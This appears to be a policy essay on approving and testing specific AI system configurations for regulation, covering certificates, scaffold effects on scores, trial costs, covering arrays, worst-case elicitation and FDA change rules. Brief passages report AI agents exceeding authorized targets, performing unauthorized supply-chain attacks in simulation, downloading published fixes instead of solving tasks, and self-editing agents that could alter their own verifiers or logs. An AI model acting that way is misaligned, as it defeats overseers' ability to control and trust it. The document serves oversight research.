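# Approving specific AI configurations: can it work for products, APIs and open-weight models?

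## Writing down the approved configuration

An AI system consists of a model and everything set around it when it runs: the instructions it receives, the tools it can use, the software that calls it, the computing it may spend, its safeguards and its permissions. Together these make up the system's configuration. If the model uses its tools to carry out a task over many steps, developers call the system an agent. A regulator or safety reviewer could approve one named configuration instead of the model as a whole, and record it in a certificate. The approval would lapse if the configuration changed beyond stated limits. One model could then have approval for use in a coding product with few permissions, but not in a product that lets it move money.

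A certificate must describe a configuration precisely enough that two inspectors comparing it with a running system would agree on whether the system matches. That requires recording much more than the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the trouble to three changes in the product. None of them affected the weights or the API, the remote access that outside customers use, so a certificate that recorded only the weights would still have matched the product throughout those six weeks.

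### What each field can hold

Weights are the easiest field to fix exactly. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and altering one bit of the file alters the string. The same weights can still behave a little differently on other hardware or at lower numerical precision, so the schema in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) records batch size, precision and device as well as the hash. An outside reviewer cannot hash a model that never leaves its developer's servers. For that case, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) substitutes a signed statement from the provider tying a model name to a versioned endpoint. The reviewer has to trust that statement and cannot check it against the weights. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*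 (2026) sensibly requires an identity that nobody has verified to be recorded as unverified. A bare product name is weaker still, because the model it refers to can change. The Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) shows that Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model on November 9, so a certificate for "the default Fable model" would have referred to a different model from that date.

A hash also fixes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. Small edits to this prompt can affect performance. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code less wordy, found that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and removed it four days later. According to LeadDev, the instruction capped text between tool calls at 25 words. The certificate should include the full text next to the hash, because a reviewer can use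 the hash to detect a change but not to see what changed. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, could build a version history of Anthropic's chat prompts only because the company publishes them. Many prompts are also templates, with slots for the date or the user's name. The hash then covers only the template, so the certificate also has to limit what may go into each slot.

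Tools are harder to record. A tool has a definition, which the model reads (name, description, input format), and an implementation, which runs when the model calls it. Anyone can hash the definition, but the implementation may be on someone else's server and change without notice. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent test inputs to 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks, and 7 of 59 tools departed from their recorded responses although the pinned version numbers had not changed. A hash of the definition cannot detect a change that is only in behaviour. *ETDI* (2025) reports that much client software does not recheck even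 the definition once a user has approved the tool.

Chen and colleagues propose storing a tool's responses to a bank of test inputs at approval and comparing its later responses against them. This limits how much a remote tool can change undetected, but it doesn't ensure that the tool stays the same. In their trials, two altered tools gave the right response to every stored input and still corrupted the agent's work.

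Scaffold code, the software that calls the model and decides what happens next, can be identified by an exact hash like any other program, provided the operator turns automatic updates off. It deserves the same attention as the prompt. The second of the three Claude Code faults was a caching bug, shipped on March 26, that made the agent repeatedly discard its own reasoning mid-session. Inspecting the weights or the prompt would not have revealed it.

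Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is usually a named setting, such as "high", which a certificate can specify, though the provider can still change what that setting does. The inference budget is the computing that the system may spend on a task, in tokens (words or parts of words), minutes or attempts. Actual use varies from run to run, so the certificate can only state a maximum. For a safeguard such as a classifier that screens requests, the version and blocking threshold are easy to record exactly, but an exact entry penalizes operators who fix a flaw as soon as it is found. A better entry is probably "this version or a later one that passes the same tests".

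A certificate can specify most of an agent's permissions as a list. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for agents in banks in their working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They treat an agent with read-only credentials in a sandbox as a different risk from the same product with production credentials, and they ask for the prohibited actions as well as the permitted ones. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues for such a list because an operator can sign it, archive it and compare it line by line with last month's. The human approval step is hard to capture in a list. If the approval log shows people clicking yes by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate. A certificate can also limit the permitted users by category, number and sign-in requirement, but these limits don't determine what a permitted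 person will ask for.

A certificate cannot specify the content an agent will receive or store after approval. User messages and retrieved documents arrive later, and the documents may carry instructions planted for the agent to follow. An operator can hash the memory an agent starts with but not the memory it will build up. For all of these, the certificate can still name allowed sources, cap lengths, require logs and order memory wiped between tasks.

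### Exact identity, equivalents and envelopes

With the fields filled in, somebody must still decide how closely a running system has to resemble them.

Exact identity requires every recorded field to match its approved value. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) builds such a gate: just before the model runs, software compares the model, each pinned tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved values, and refuses the request if any differ. So far the gate exists only in a simulation, and it checks only those three things, so it would not detect a cut in reasoning effort. A larger problem is that an exact match expires quickly. Bonsai's *Claude Code Pulse*, a software vendor's tally of the official changelog, counts 385 versions between April 2, 2025 and September 3, 2026, or about one every 32 hours. Each new version would end the approval, even if it only fixed bugs.

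A class of equivalents avoids this by declaring some differences irrelevant. In *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a scheme for updating robots in service, an agent's identity hash covers the names of its capabilities, its persona and its policy files, but not the version of each capability. An operator can upgrade the "grasp" routine from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 without changing the hash, so the operator's certificate stays valid. The hash doesn't show whether the new routine is as safe as the old one. Someone has to judge that the two are equivalent, and that judgment can be wrong even when it is based on data. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on March 4, after its internal tests had rated medium only slightly worse on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users disagreed, and the company reversed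 the change on April 7. A regulator with the same test results might well have put both settings in one class.

An envelope states limits and approves everything inside them. Regulators in other fields use similar approaches, such as approving variants within a vehicle type or letting a medical-device maker clear future changes in advance. The difficulty for AI systems is the number of configurations an envelope can contain. If an operator offers twenty optional tools, each on or off, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Four effort levels and three safeguard settings multiply that by twelve, to 12,582,912 configurations, even with a fixed prompt. Running each once for one minute, one after another, would take almost 24 years. If every tool also comes in an old and a new version, it has three states (off, old or new) instead of two, and the total passes 41 billion.

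If approval required exact identity, each of these would need its own certificate. An envelope covers them all in one line ("any of these tools, at any effort, with any of these safeguards"), but testers will have tried at most a small fraction of the combinations it permits. Most of them are surely unremarkable. The ones that matter are those in which harmless parts combine into something riskier. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, though no single agent has the power to do all three.

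Stripe's internal platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, which allows more than 2^1000 combinations, a number with 302 digits. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a single profile for such a platform would be too broad to constrain anything. They propose instead to certify a ceiling, which is a claim that software blocks certain classes of action for every agent on the platform. One counterexample would refute it. The ceiling doesn't cover whether any given agent does its work well, and that seems the right division. An envelope is fairly safe where software enforces its limits, as with permissions, but much less reliable where it amounts to a prediction that untested settings will behave like tested ones. A workable certificate will probably require an exact match on some fields and set bounds on others.

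### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

All of this assumes that the configuration changes when a person changes it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, survey agents for which that is false. They write an agent's configuration at time t as

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), with Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ).

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for what the survey calls the scaffold: prompts p, memory m, tools T and control logic g, such as routing and safety constraints. The definition excludes the working state of a task in progress, such as intermediate plans, because the agent discards it when the task ends. In what the survey calls scaffolding improvement, the agent runs, draws a lesson from the run (from a failed test or a self-critique, for example) and makes a lasting edit to Σ. So θₜ₊₁ = θₜ while Σₜ₊₁ differs from Σₜ, which means the weight hash still matches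 as the other fields drift. The definition also covers ordinary products. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next is changing m, so it has a new configuration after each note.

How much this undermines the idea of a named configuration depends on when the edits happen. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the variants on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of its descendants. A reviewer could pick one descendant, hash it and approve it, and ignore the others. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) provides a way to keep track of such versions, giving each item a lasting identity and every revision a separate, unchangeable record. Live-SWE-agent is harder to approve this way because it changes while it works on a real software issue. It starts from a minimal scaffold and extends it, chiefly by making itself tools, so by the end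 of the job it is running in a configuration that no reviewer has seen.

A regulator could forbid self-editing in approved systems, but this would give up its benefits. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) sets out a rule of this kind for skills, the packaged instructions that an agent loads. Under the rule, a loaded skill cannot change during a session. Any attempt to edit it needs a human decision and is logged with hashes from before and after. An edited skill must be verified again before the next session.

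The alternative is to approve the process of change. In the survey's formalism, a candidate scaffold replaces the old one only if a verifier V (unit tests, regression suites, safety checks) accepts it. A certificate could then name the starting scaffold, the verifier and some hard limits. But a verifier that measures only coding performance will accept a scaffold that codes better and has dropped a precaution. Also, in full self-modification, as Ren and colleagues describe it, the improvement procedure is part of the scaffold and can change along with the agent. If the agent can write to V, the permissions or the log, it can alter the safeguards that the certificate depends on.

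### A proposal for machine-readable authorization

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) offers the fullest design so far for turning such a record into a licence that other computers can check. The paper describes a deployment as S = (M, D, A, H, C, U): the model, its data, the actions available to it, how humans are involved, the control and shutdown mechanisms, and the intended use. An assessment gives the deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. The deployment passes if every score reaches the threshold for its jurisdiction and field of use. In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must reach the threshold too. The outcome is approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An approved deployment receives a signed certificate with its scope, the policy version,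 any conditions, an expiry date, its revocation status and a hash of the evidence file. A public log lists revocations, so a hospital or an insurer could check in one query whether a system may run.

The proposal rightly ties the licence to a deployment, makes it expire, and states its conditions in a form that software can test. But the six-part description has no entry for the prompt, the scaffold or the inference budget, which are the fields that changed in the Claude Code episode. Saparning would revoke a certificate when a system "changes beyond its approved scope", and without those entries an inspector could not tell that this had happened.

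The scoring rule also has a slip. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, but requires the risk score to be *at least* the threshold, so, read literally, the rule fails systems whose risk is too low. Externality has the same fault, and scoring safety instead of risk would fix both. His claims for cryptography have a more serious problem. He expects a hash mismatch to expose a fake audit, but a mismatch only shows that the file has changed since it was hashed. The hash will still match if the audit was false from the start, or if the audit was honest but the operator has since replaced the system. He reports no trial of the scheme.

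### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for an invented coding agent at an invented bank, and its hashes are shortened. Its claim, prohibited actions and one-month validity period follow Hsu and colleagues' coding-agent example. The other entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Required match |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | CA-0147, revision 3. Holder: Larch Bank. Issued December 1, 2026; expires December 31, 2026 | Exact |
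| Approved use | Multi-step coding work on 14 listed internal repositories, ending in a pull request (a proposed change). A person approves every merge | Envelope |
| Weights | Mason-2, SHA-256 7c1e…a90d, 8-bit precision, listed processor type, batch size up to 16. The assessor computed the hash on Larch's servers | Exact, except batch size |
| System prompt | SHA-256 e24b…07f3, full text attached. One slot: repository name, from the list | Exact template, bounded slot |
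| Scaffold | Container image 5d20…bb18. Automatic updates off. The agent cannot write to its own code, prompt or tool list | Exact |
| Tools | Read files; search code; edit a branch; run tests; open or comment on a pull request; look up package documentation. Larch may switch any of them off and may add none | Envelope: 2^6 = 64 subsets |
| Remote service | Documentation lookup only. Definition hash 91aa…3c5e, plus 200 stored responses; Larch checks 40 at random each morning and disconnects the tool on a mismatch | Bounded |
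| Effort and budget | Medium or high effort; at most 400,000 tokens, 60 minutes and one attempt per task | Bounded |
| Safeguards | Misuse classifier 4.2, always on. A later version may replace it once it passes the attached test set | Equivalents |
| Permissions | Read the listed repositories; write to unprotected branches; reach the documentation host and no other. Prohibited: merging, deploying, changing branch protection, access controls or pipeline settings, reading secrets | Exact |
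| Users | Up to 300 signed-in Larch engineers; no shared accounts, no customers | Bounded |
| Memory | Empty when a task starts; Larch deletes it when the task ends | Exact at the start |
| Left open | User messages, repository and issue text, documentation pages. Larch logs them for 90 days | None |
| Tested | 8 of the 128 combinations of tools and effort: all tools on at both levels, and each tool off in turn at high effort | For information |
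| Void at once if | The weights, prompt template, scaffold or permissions change; Larch adds a tool; or the approval log shows reviewers accepting merges by reflex | For information |

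## Testing configurations: what one result says about the next

Larch Bank's certificate permits 128 combinations of tools and effort, and its testers tried eight of them. A reviewer has to assume the other 120 would have given similar results in order to approve them. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this is often true, but the exceptions are large and hard to predict.

### How far a scaffold moves a score

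The most striking exception comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter scaffold, but at different effort settings. When both scaffolds are run at high effort, the gap is wider, at 54.8% against 99.9%.

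With the Standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The high-effort runs cost $18,817 with Provider Adapter and $40,705 with Standard.

OpenAI had noticed the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after engineers turned on two API settings. The official scaffold had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later result with Astra supports its explanation.

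A scaffold can also do part of the model's work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for weaker ones, using four benchmarks of questions about what people in a described scene believe or want. Each builder model saw 5% of the questions with their answers, wrote code around the weaker model, checked its score on that sample and revised the code. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full test set. GPT-5.4-mini was the weaker model in 57 of the 72 runs. Its average accuracy was 0.488 without a scaffold and 0.763 with one, and all 57 runs beat the unaided score. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold, so testing only the bare models would have misled a reviewer about which system was stronger.

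Much of the gain came from ordinary code that solved part of the question or forced the answer into the right format. On one benchmark, the best scaffolds reached a perfect score because the answers followed a rule that code could apply. Most real work doesn't follow such a rule. A better model also gained less. Gemini-3.5-flash started at 0.761, gained 0.110 on average and got slightly worse on two of the four benchmarks. The building process wasn't very consistent either. In one case, scores from repeated builds under identical settings differed by 0.201.

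Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, also found that elaborate scaffolds add little to strong models. They used past data-science competitions, held the model, hardware and time fixed, and added scaffold features one at a time. Letting the model read files and run code itself, instead of only replying in text, helped by far the most. Adding search procedures, helper agents and parallel copies brought no significant gain. Three copies that worked in parallel and broadcast messages to each other did worse than a single plain session, with a medal rate of 33.3% against 55.7%. Much of that loss came from submitting the wrong entry, since their best entries would have earned 53.0%. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate scaffolds was still ahead, though within the margin of error.

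Comparisons between finished products show smaller differences on average. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in five scaffolds at three effort levels, making 53,100 attempts at 100 everyday assistant tasks. The scaffolds' average scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%, while the models' ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. OpenClaw, which several of the researchers maintain, came first among the scaffolds by 0.01 points. Individual models' scores varied much more between scaffolds than these averages did. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in a scaffold called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better in Claude Code (41.9%) than in Pi (35.9%). *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business operations, reports a median gap of 8.6 percentage points between the same model's best and worst scaffold, and a maximum of 15.4.

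Some of the difference between scaffolds' results is due to chance. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) found that most differences between scaffolds were about as large as those between repeated runs of an identical setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of rerunning the same setup, using seven models in three coding scaffolds. On 45 hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% in both cases. A few pairings of model and scaffold still stood out. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, a scaffold called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it didn't continue answers that hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those two scaffolds on the hard tasks.

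Liu and Han also calculated how many tasks a tester needs to detect such differences. With 45 tasks, a tester detects a gap of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 5 points four times in five. So a reviewer who finds no difference between two configurations on a few dozen tasks has little evidence that they perform equally well.

These findings can be reconciled. A scaffold seems to matter most when it supplies or withholds something the model needs, such as memory or the ability to run code. Mature products mostly supply these things, so switching between them changes little on average. The effect also depends on which model a developer pairs with which scaffold. This matters for approval because a certificate names one model, and a reviewer can't tell from a small average effect across twelve models whether that model is an exception.

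### Safety scores move too

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered through a plain API call and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate calls answer them and combines the results. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

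Some of the 7.3-point drop probably reflects a change in the questions rather than a less safe model. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options before passing the parts on. Gringras found that asking the same questions with or without options shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks he compared. His conclusion that developers should test each configuration still holds, because whatever caused the drop, a score from the bare model would have misled a reviewer about the scaffolded one.

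*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports similar swings in the values that agents express. Kimi K2.5 scored 3.50 for "purity" in Claude Code and 7.03 in OpenClaw. The same scaffold could also raise one model's score and lower another's, so a developer can't correct for its effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

### More tokens, higher scores

The inference budget has a more regular effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long a cyber task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls below 80%. *More compute, more capability* reports that this length rises at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit per task is raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below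 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a separate exercise with up to 100 million tokens, AISI judged that performance would probably keep improving beyond that limit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that all four agent systems it compared kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, with diminishing returns.

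A test that stops while the score is still climbing therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. But models soon stopped gaining from extra tokens on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, and AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that more spending raised success on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, but not meaningfully on a defensive security benchmark. If that holds generally, a regulator who raises a token limit may help attackers more than defenders.

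When a certificate sets a maximum token budget, the practical rule is to test at that maximum. Larch Bank's agent is allowed to spend up to 400,000 tokens on a task, so a result obtained with 100,000 wouldn't cover everything the certificate allows.

### What the trials would cost

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a configuration fails on fewer than 1% of tasks. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The tester needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5%:

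0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 trials without a failure. With one failure, supporting the same claim takes 473 trials, and with two it takes 628. Lowering the permitted failure rate to 0.1% raises the number of trials needed without a failure to 2,995.

Testing 1,000 configurations with 299 trials each takes 299,000 trials. AISI paid about $10 on average for a cyber run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, one configuration costs about $3,000 to test and 1,000 cost about $3 million. Many tasks are much cheaper to run, but the number of configurations soon outweighs any saving. Testing every combination of twenty optional tools this way would take about 314 million trials and cost about $3.1 billion.

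Even 299,000 trials would leave some bad configurations in the approved set. If all 1,000 failed exactly 1% of the time, about 50 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about the whole set at once, the tester could require 986 trials of each configuration without a failure, or 986,000 altogether. Even the 299-trial test would reject most configurations that fail once in 200 tasks, half the permitted rate, because each has only a 22% chance of completing it without a failure.

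Testers can save money on bad configurations by stopping at the first failure. With a configuration that fails one time in ten, they would stop after ten trials on average. A configuration that passes still needs all 299 trials. AISI has released a tool called optstop that follows a related idea, running more trials where uncertainty is high and stopping where an estimate is precise or stable enough.

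The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the tasks the system will be used for. Running one prompt 299 times gives little information about other prompts. Testers cannot sample future requests, so the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated uncertainty.

### Covering arrays

Software testers ran into this problem long before AI agents. One of their methods is the covering array, a small set of configurations chosen so that every pair of options appears in every possible setting. Twenty on/off tools form 190 pairs. Each pair has four settings (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 760 settings to cover. Eight configurations are enough:

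| Configuration | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | All twenty |
| 3 | A B C D E F G H I J |
| 4 | A B C D K L M N O P |
| 5 | A E F G K L M Q R S |
| 6 | B E H I K N O Q R T |
| 7 | C F H J L N P Q S T |
| 8 | D G I J M O P R S T |

Configurations 1 and 2 cover "both off" and "both on" for every pair of tools. In the other six, each tool is on exactly three times, and no two tools are on in the same three configurations. There are twenty ways to choose three configurations out of six, one for each tool. Because any two tools have different sets of three, each is on at least once while the other is off.

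Running 299 trials on each of the eight configurations takes 2,392 trials, which would cost about $24,000 at AISI's average price. Larch Bank could have used the same method. Its testers tried eight combinations but switched off only one tool at a time, so they never tested the agent with two tools missing. Six well-chosen combinations would have covered every pair of settings among the six tools and two effort levels.

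The saving depends on problems coming from one setting or from two together. Twenty tools form 1,140 groups of three, with 9,120 possible settings, and the eight configurations in the table miss 2,160 of them. For example, tools A and B are on together in configurations 2, 3 and 4, but C is also on in all three. Suppose A reads customer records, B sends email and C asks a person for approval. The testers would never see the agent read records and send email without the approval step, which is surely one of the combinations they would most want to see. They could add it by hand, but only if somebody thought of it. Larger arrays can cover groups of three or more, but covering every setting of any t tools takes at least 2ᵗ configurations, which for all twenty tools means testing every combination.

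Random trials estimate how often the system fails in normal use, but an attacker looks for the worst case, choosing the tools and wording and trying again after every refusal. A system that fails on 0.1% of attempts is well within a 1% limit, yet someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts.

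### Approving the strongest configuration

One way to reduce testing is to test only the most capable configuration and let every weaker one inherit its approval. This is the dominance argument. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies a similar idea to whole models. Developers who sign up may have to publish less safety documentation for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that a "similarly safe" model can also be exempt from outside evaluation, and that similarity is judged by comparable benchmark results and features such as architecture.

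For capability, the argument works provided that the larger configuration has everything the smaller one has, plus extras that the agent can ignore without performing worse. The larger configuration can then do whatever the smaller one can, so if it can't break into a test network, the smaller one can't either. Token limits come close to meeting this condition, because a run of 50 million tokens includes the first 2.5 million, and any success within those counts.

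Other additions often fail to meet it. With ARC Prize's Standard scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort. The parallel agents that Brilliantov and colleagues tested had more equipment than the single session but won fewer medals. AISI reports that newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. So the "strongest" configuration has to mean the one that is strongest at the particular harmful task, and a tester can find it only by trying several.

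The argument fails more badly for safety, because a configuration may be weaker in that it lacks a safeguard. Suppose Larch Bank switches to a cheaper model and drops the misuse classifier. The new system may do worse on every coding test and still answer harmful requests that the old one blocked. Even a change that Larch's certificate permits can have this effect. If an engineer switches off the "run tests" tool, the agent becomes less capable and more likely to propose broken code.

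A less capable model may also behave worse. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. An approval of Astra based on this test should not extend to Sol. But AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. So the more capable model is not reliably the safer or the more dangerous of the two.

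The dominance argument can therefore support a claim that no configuration in an envelope can do a particular harmful thing, but not a claim that they all stay within their permissions or refuse dangerous requests. To support those claims, a tester has to run the configurations that people will use.

### Worst-case elicitation

Worst-case elicitation uses the valid part of the dominance argument. The tester builds the strongest configuration they can, whether or not anyone plans to sell it, and checks whether it can do serious harm. The procedure is roughly as follows.

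1. Pick a harmful task and decide in advance what result would block approval, such as taking over a simulated company network without human help.
2. Turn off the safeguards. Refusals and classifiers hide what the model could do for someone who gets around them.
3. Build several scaffolds with the tools an expert would want, and tune them on practice tasks that are separate from the final test. Stronger models can do much of this work. The builder models that Qian and colleagues used checked their scaffolds about five times on average before submitting them.
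4. Raise the token limit until the score stops rising. AISI suggests watching the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the limit rises, and climbs again once the extra tokens only prolong hopeless runs.
5. Repeat the attempts and record the best result as well as the average, since an attacker may need only one success.
6. Read the transcripts. OpenAI discovered that the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold was discarding reasoning by looking at failed attempts. Successes need checking too. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix instead of writing one.
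7. Compare the result with the limit from the first step, and leave a margin for better scaffolds.

If the weights are public, the tester should also fine-tune the model (train it further) for the harmful task, because any user could do the same.

One investigation of one model covers every scaffold and prompt no stronger than the tester's, including those nobody has written yet. If the model falls well short even with the tester's scaffold and prompts, a reviewer can stop worrying about that harm for a while and skip the million combinations. If it succeeds, the reviewer learns much less about any particular product. A model that can take over a network with a full set of hacking tools may be harmless in Larch Bank's agent, which can reach only one outside host. Refusing every product built on that model would be safe but wasteful. To approve some of them, the reviewer has to examine the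 restrictions in each one, and approval by configuration is most useful in these cases.

The method's main weakness is that somebody may later build a better scaffold than the tester did. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games without changing the weights. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. The company is reporting on its own product, but even half that gain would upset a safety margin. Because the result depends on the tester's skill, a developer that tests its own model also has an incentive to do the elicitation poorly, which makes approval more likely. A regulator should at least record the scaffolds, the token limit, the date and whether the score was still rising, and should run the best public scaffold itself before it accepts a low score.

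## Deciding which changes need a new approval: how medical-device clearance does it

After a regulator approves a configuration, the developer will soon want to change it, so the regulator needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new approval. UN vehicle regulations and the EU's AI Act each have such a rule, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, has published unusually detailed examples of how its rule applies to software.

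### A described device for a stated use

FDA authorizes a particular device, as the maker described it, for an intended use, such as warning nurses that a patient is becoming unstable, rather than approving a technology in general. There are three main routes. In a 510(k), named after a section of the law, the maker argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. De Novo classification is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate, and FDA can write special requirements for the new category. Premarket approval (PMA), for the riskiest devices, requires the maker to show with its own evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

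According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the maker of a 510(k) device needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. Because the standard is "could", a maker whose risk assessment finds a possible significant effect must apply even when every test comes out well. A change meant to make the device significantly safer probably needs a new clearance too. The threshold is lower for PMA devices. With some exceptions, any change that affects their safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the original approval.

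FDA turns the 510(k) test into a series of questions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker just records it.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA last cleared? If so, the maker usually just records it.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? If so, the maker probably has to apply.
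4. Does it add or alter a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm? If so, the maker probably has to apply.
5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that matter to the intended use? If so, the maker probably has to apply.

A change that gets through all five questions may still need a clearance, for example if the maker has completely rewritten a core algorithm. The maker answers the questions itself. When it decides not to apply, it keeps its reasoning on file, and an FDA inspector can ask to see it.

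One of FDA's examples is a surgical robot with two sets of position sensors, which stops if their readings differ by more than a threshold. The cleared specification also limits how far the tip of the instrument may travel before the robot stops. False alarms keep halting the robot, so the maker widens the permitted travel and changes the software to match. The change isn't a security patch, and it alters the cleared specification instead of restoring it, so the maker isn't exempt under the first two questions. Under the fourth, FDA would require a new 510(k) because the travel limit protects patients from serious injury and the maker has loosened it, even though the maker's own analysis found the wider limit safe.

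In a second version of the example, the maker keeps the travel limit but improves how the software calculates movement, so that passing disturbances no longer stop the robot. The safeguard still meets its cleared specification, so the maker doesn't have to apply for a new clearance on that ground and then considers clinical performance. Both fixes aim to reduce false alarms, but only the first changes an approved limit. A reviewer of AI configurations could likewise distinguish changes to a limit in the certificate from changes that stay within it.

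FDA also requires the maker to compare each new version with the device it last cleared, not the previous version. Ten updates that each lowered an alarm's sensitivity by half a percentage point would reduce it by five points in total, though each might look insignificant alone. This rule is even more important for an AI product with hundreds of releases.

### Getting changes approved in advance

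These rules are awkward for a maker that retrains its model regularly, because each improvement can require another application. In December 2022 Congress addressed this by creating the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with its device, and if FDA authorizes both, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and the current version on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review. Both versions describe the same three parts of a plan.

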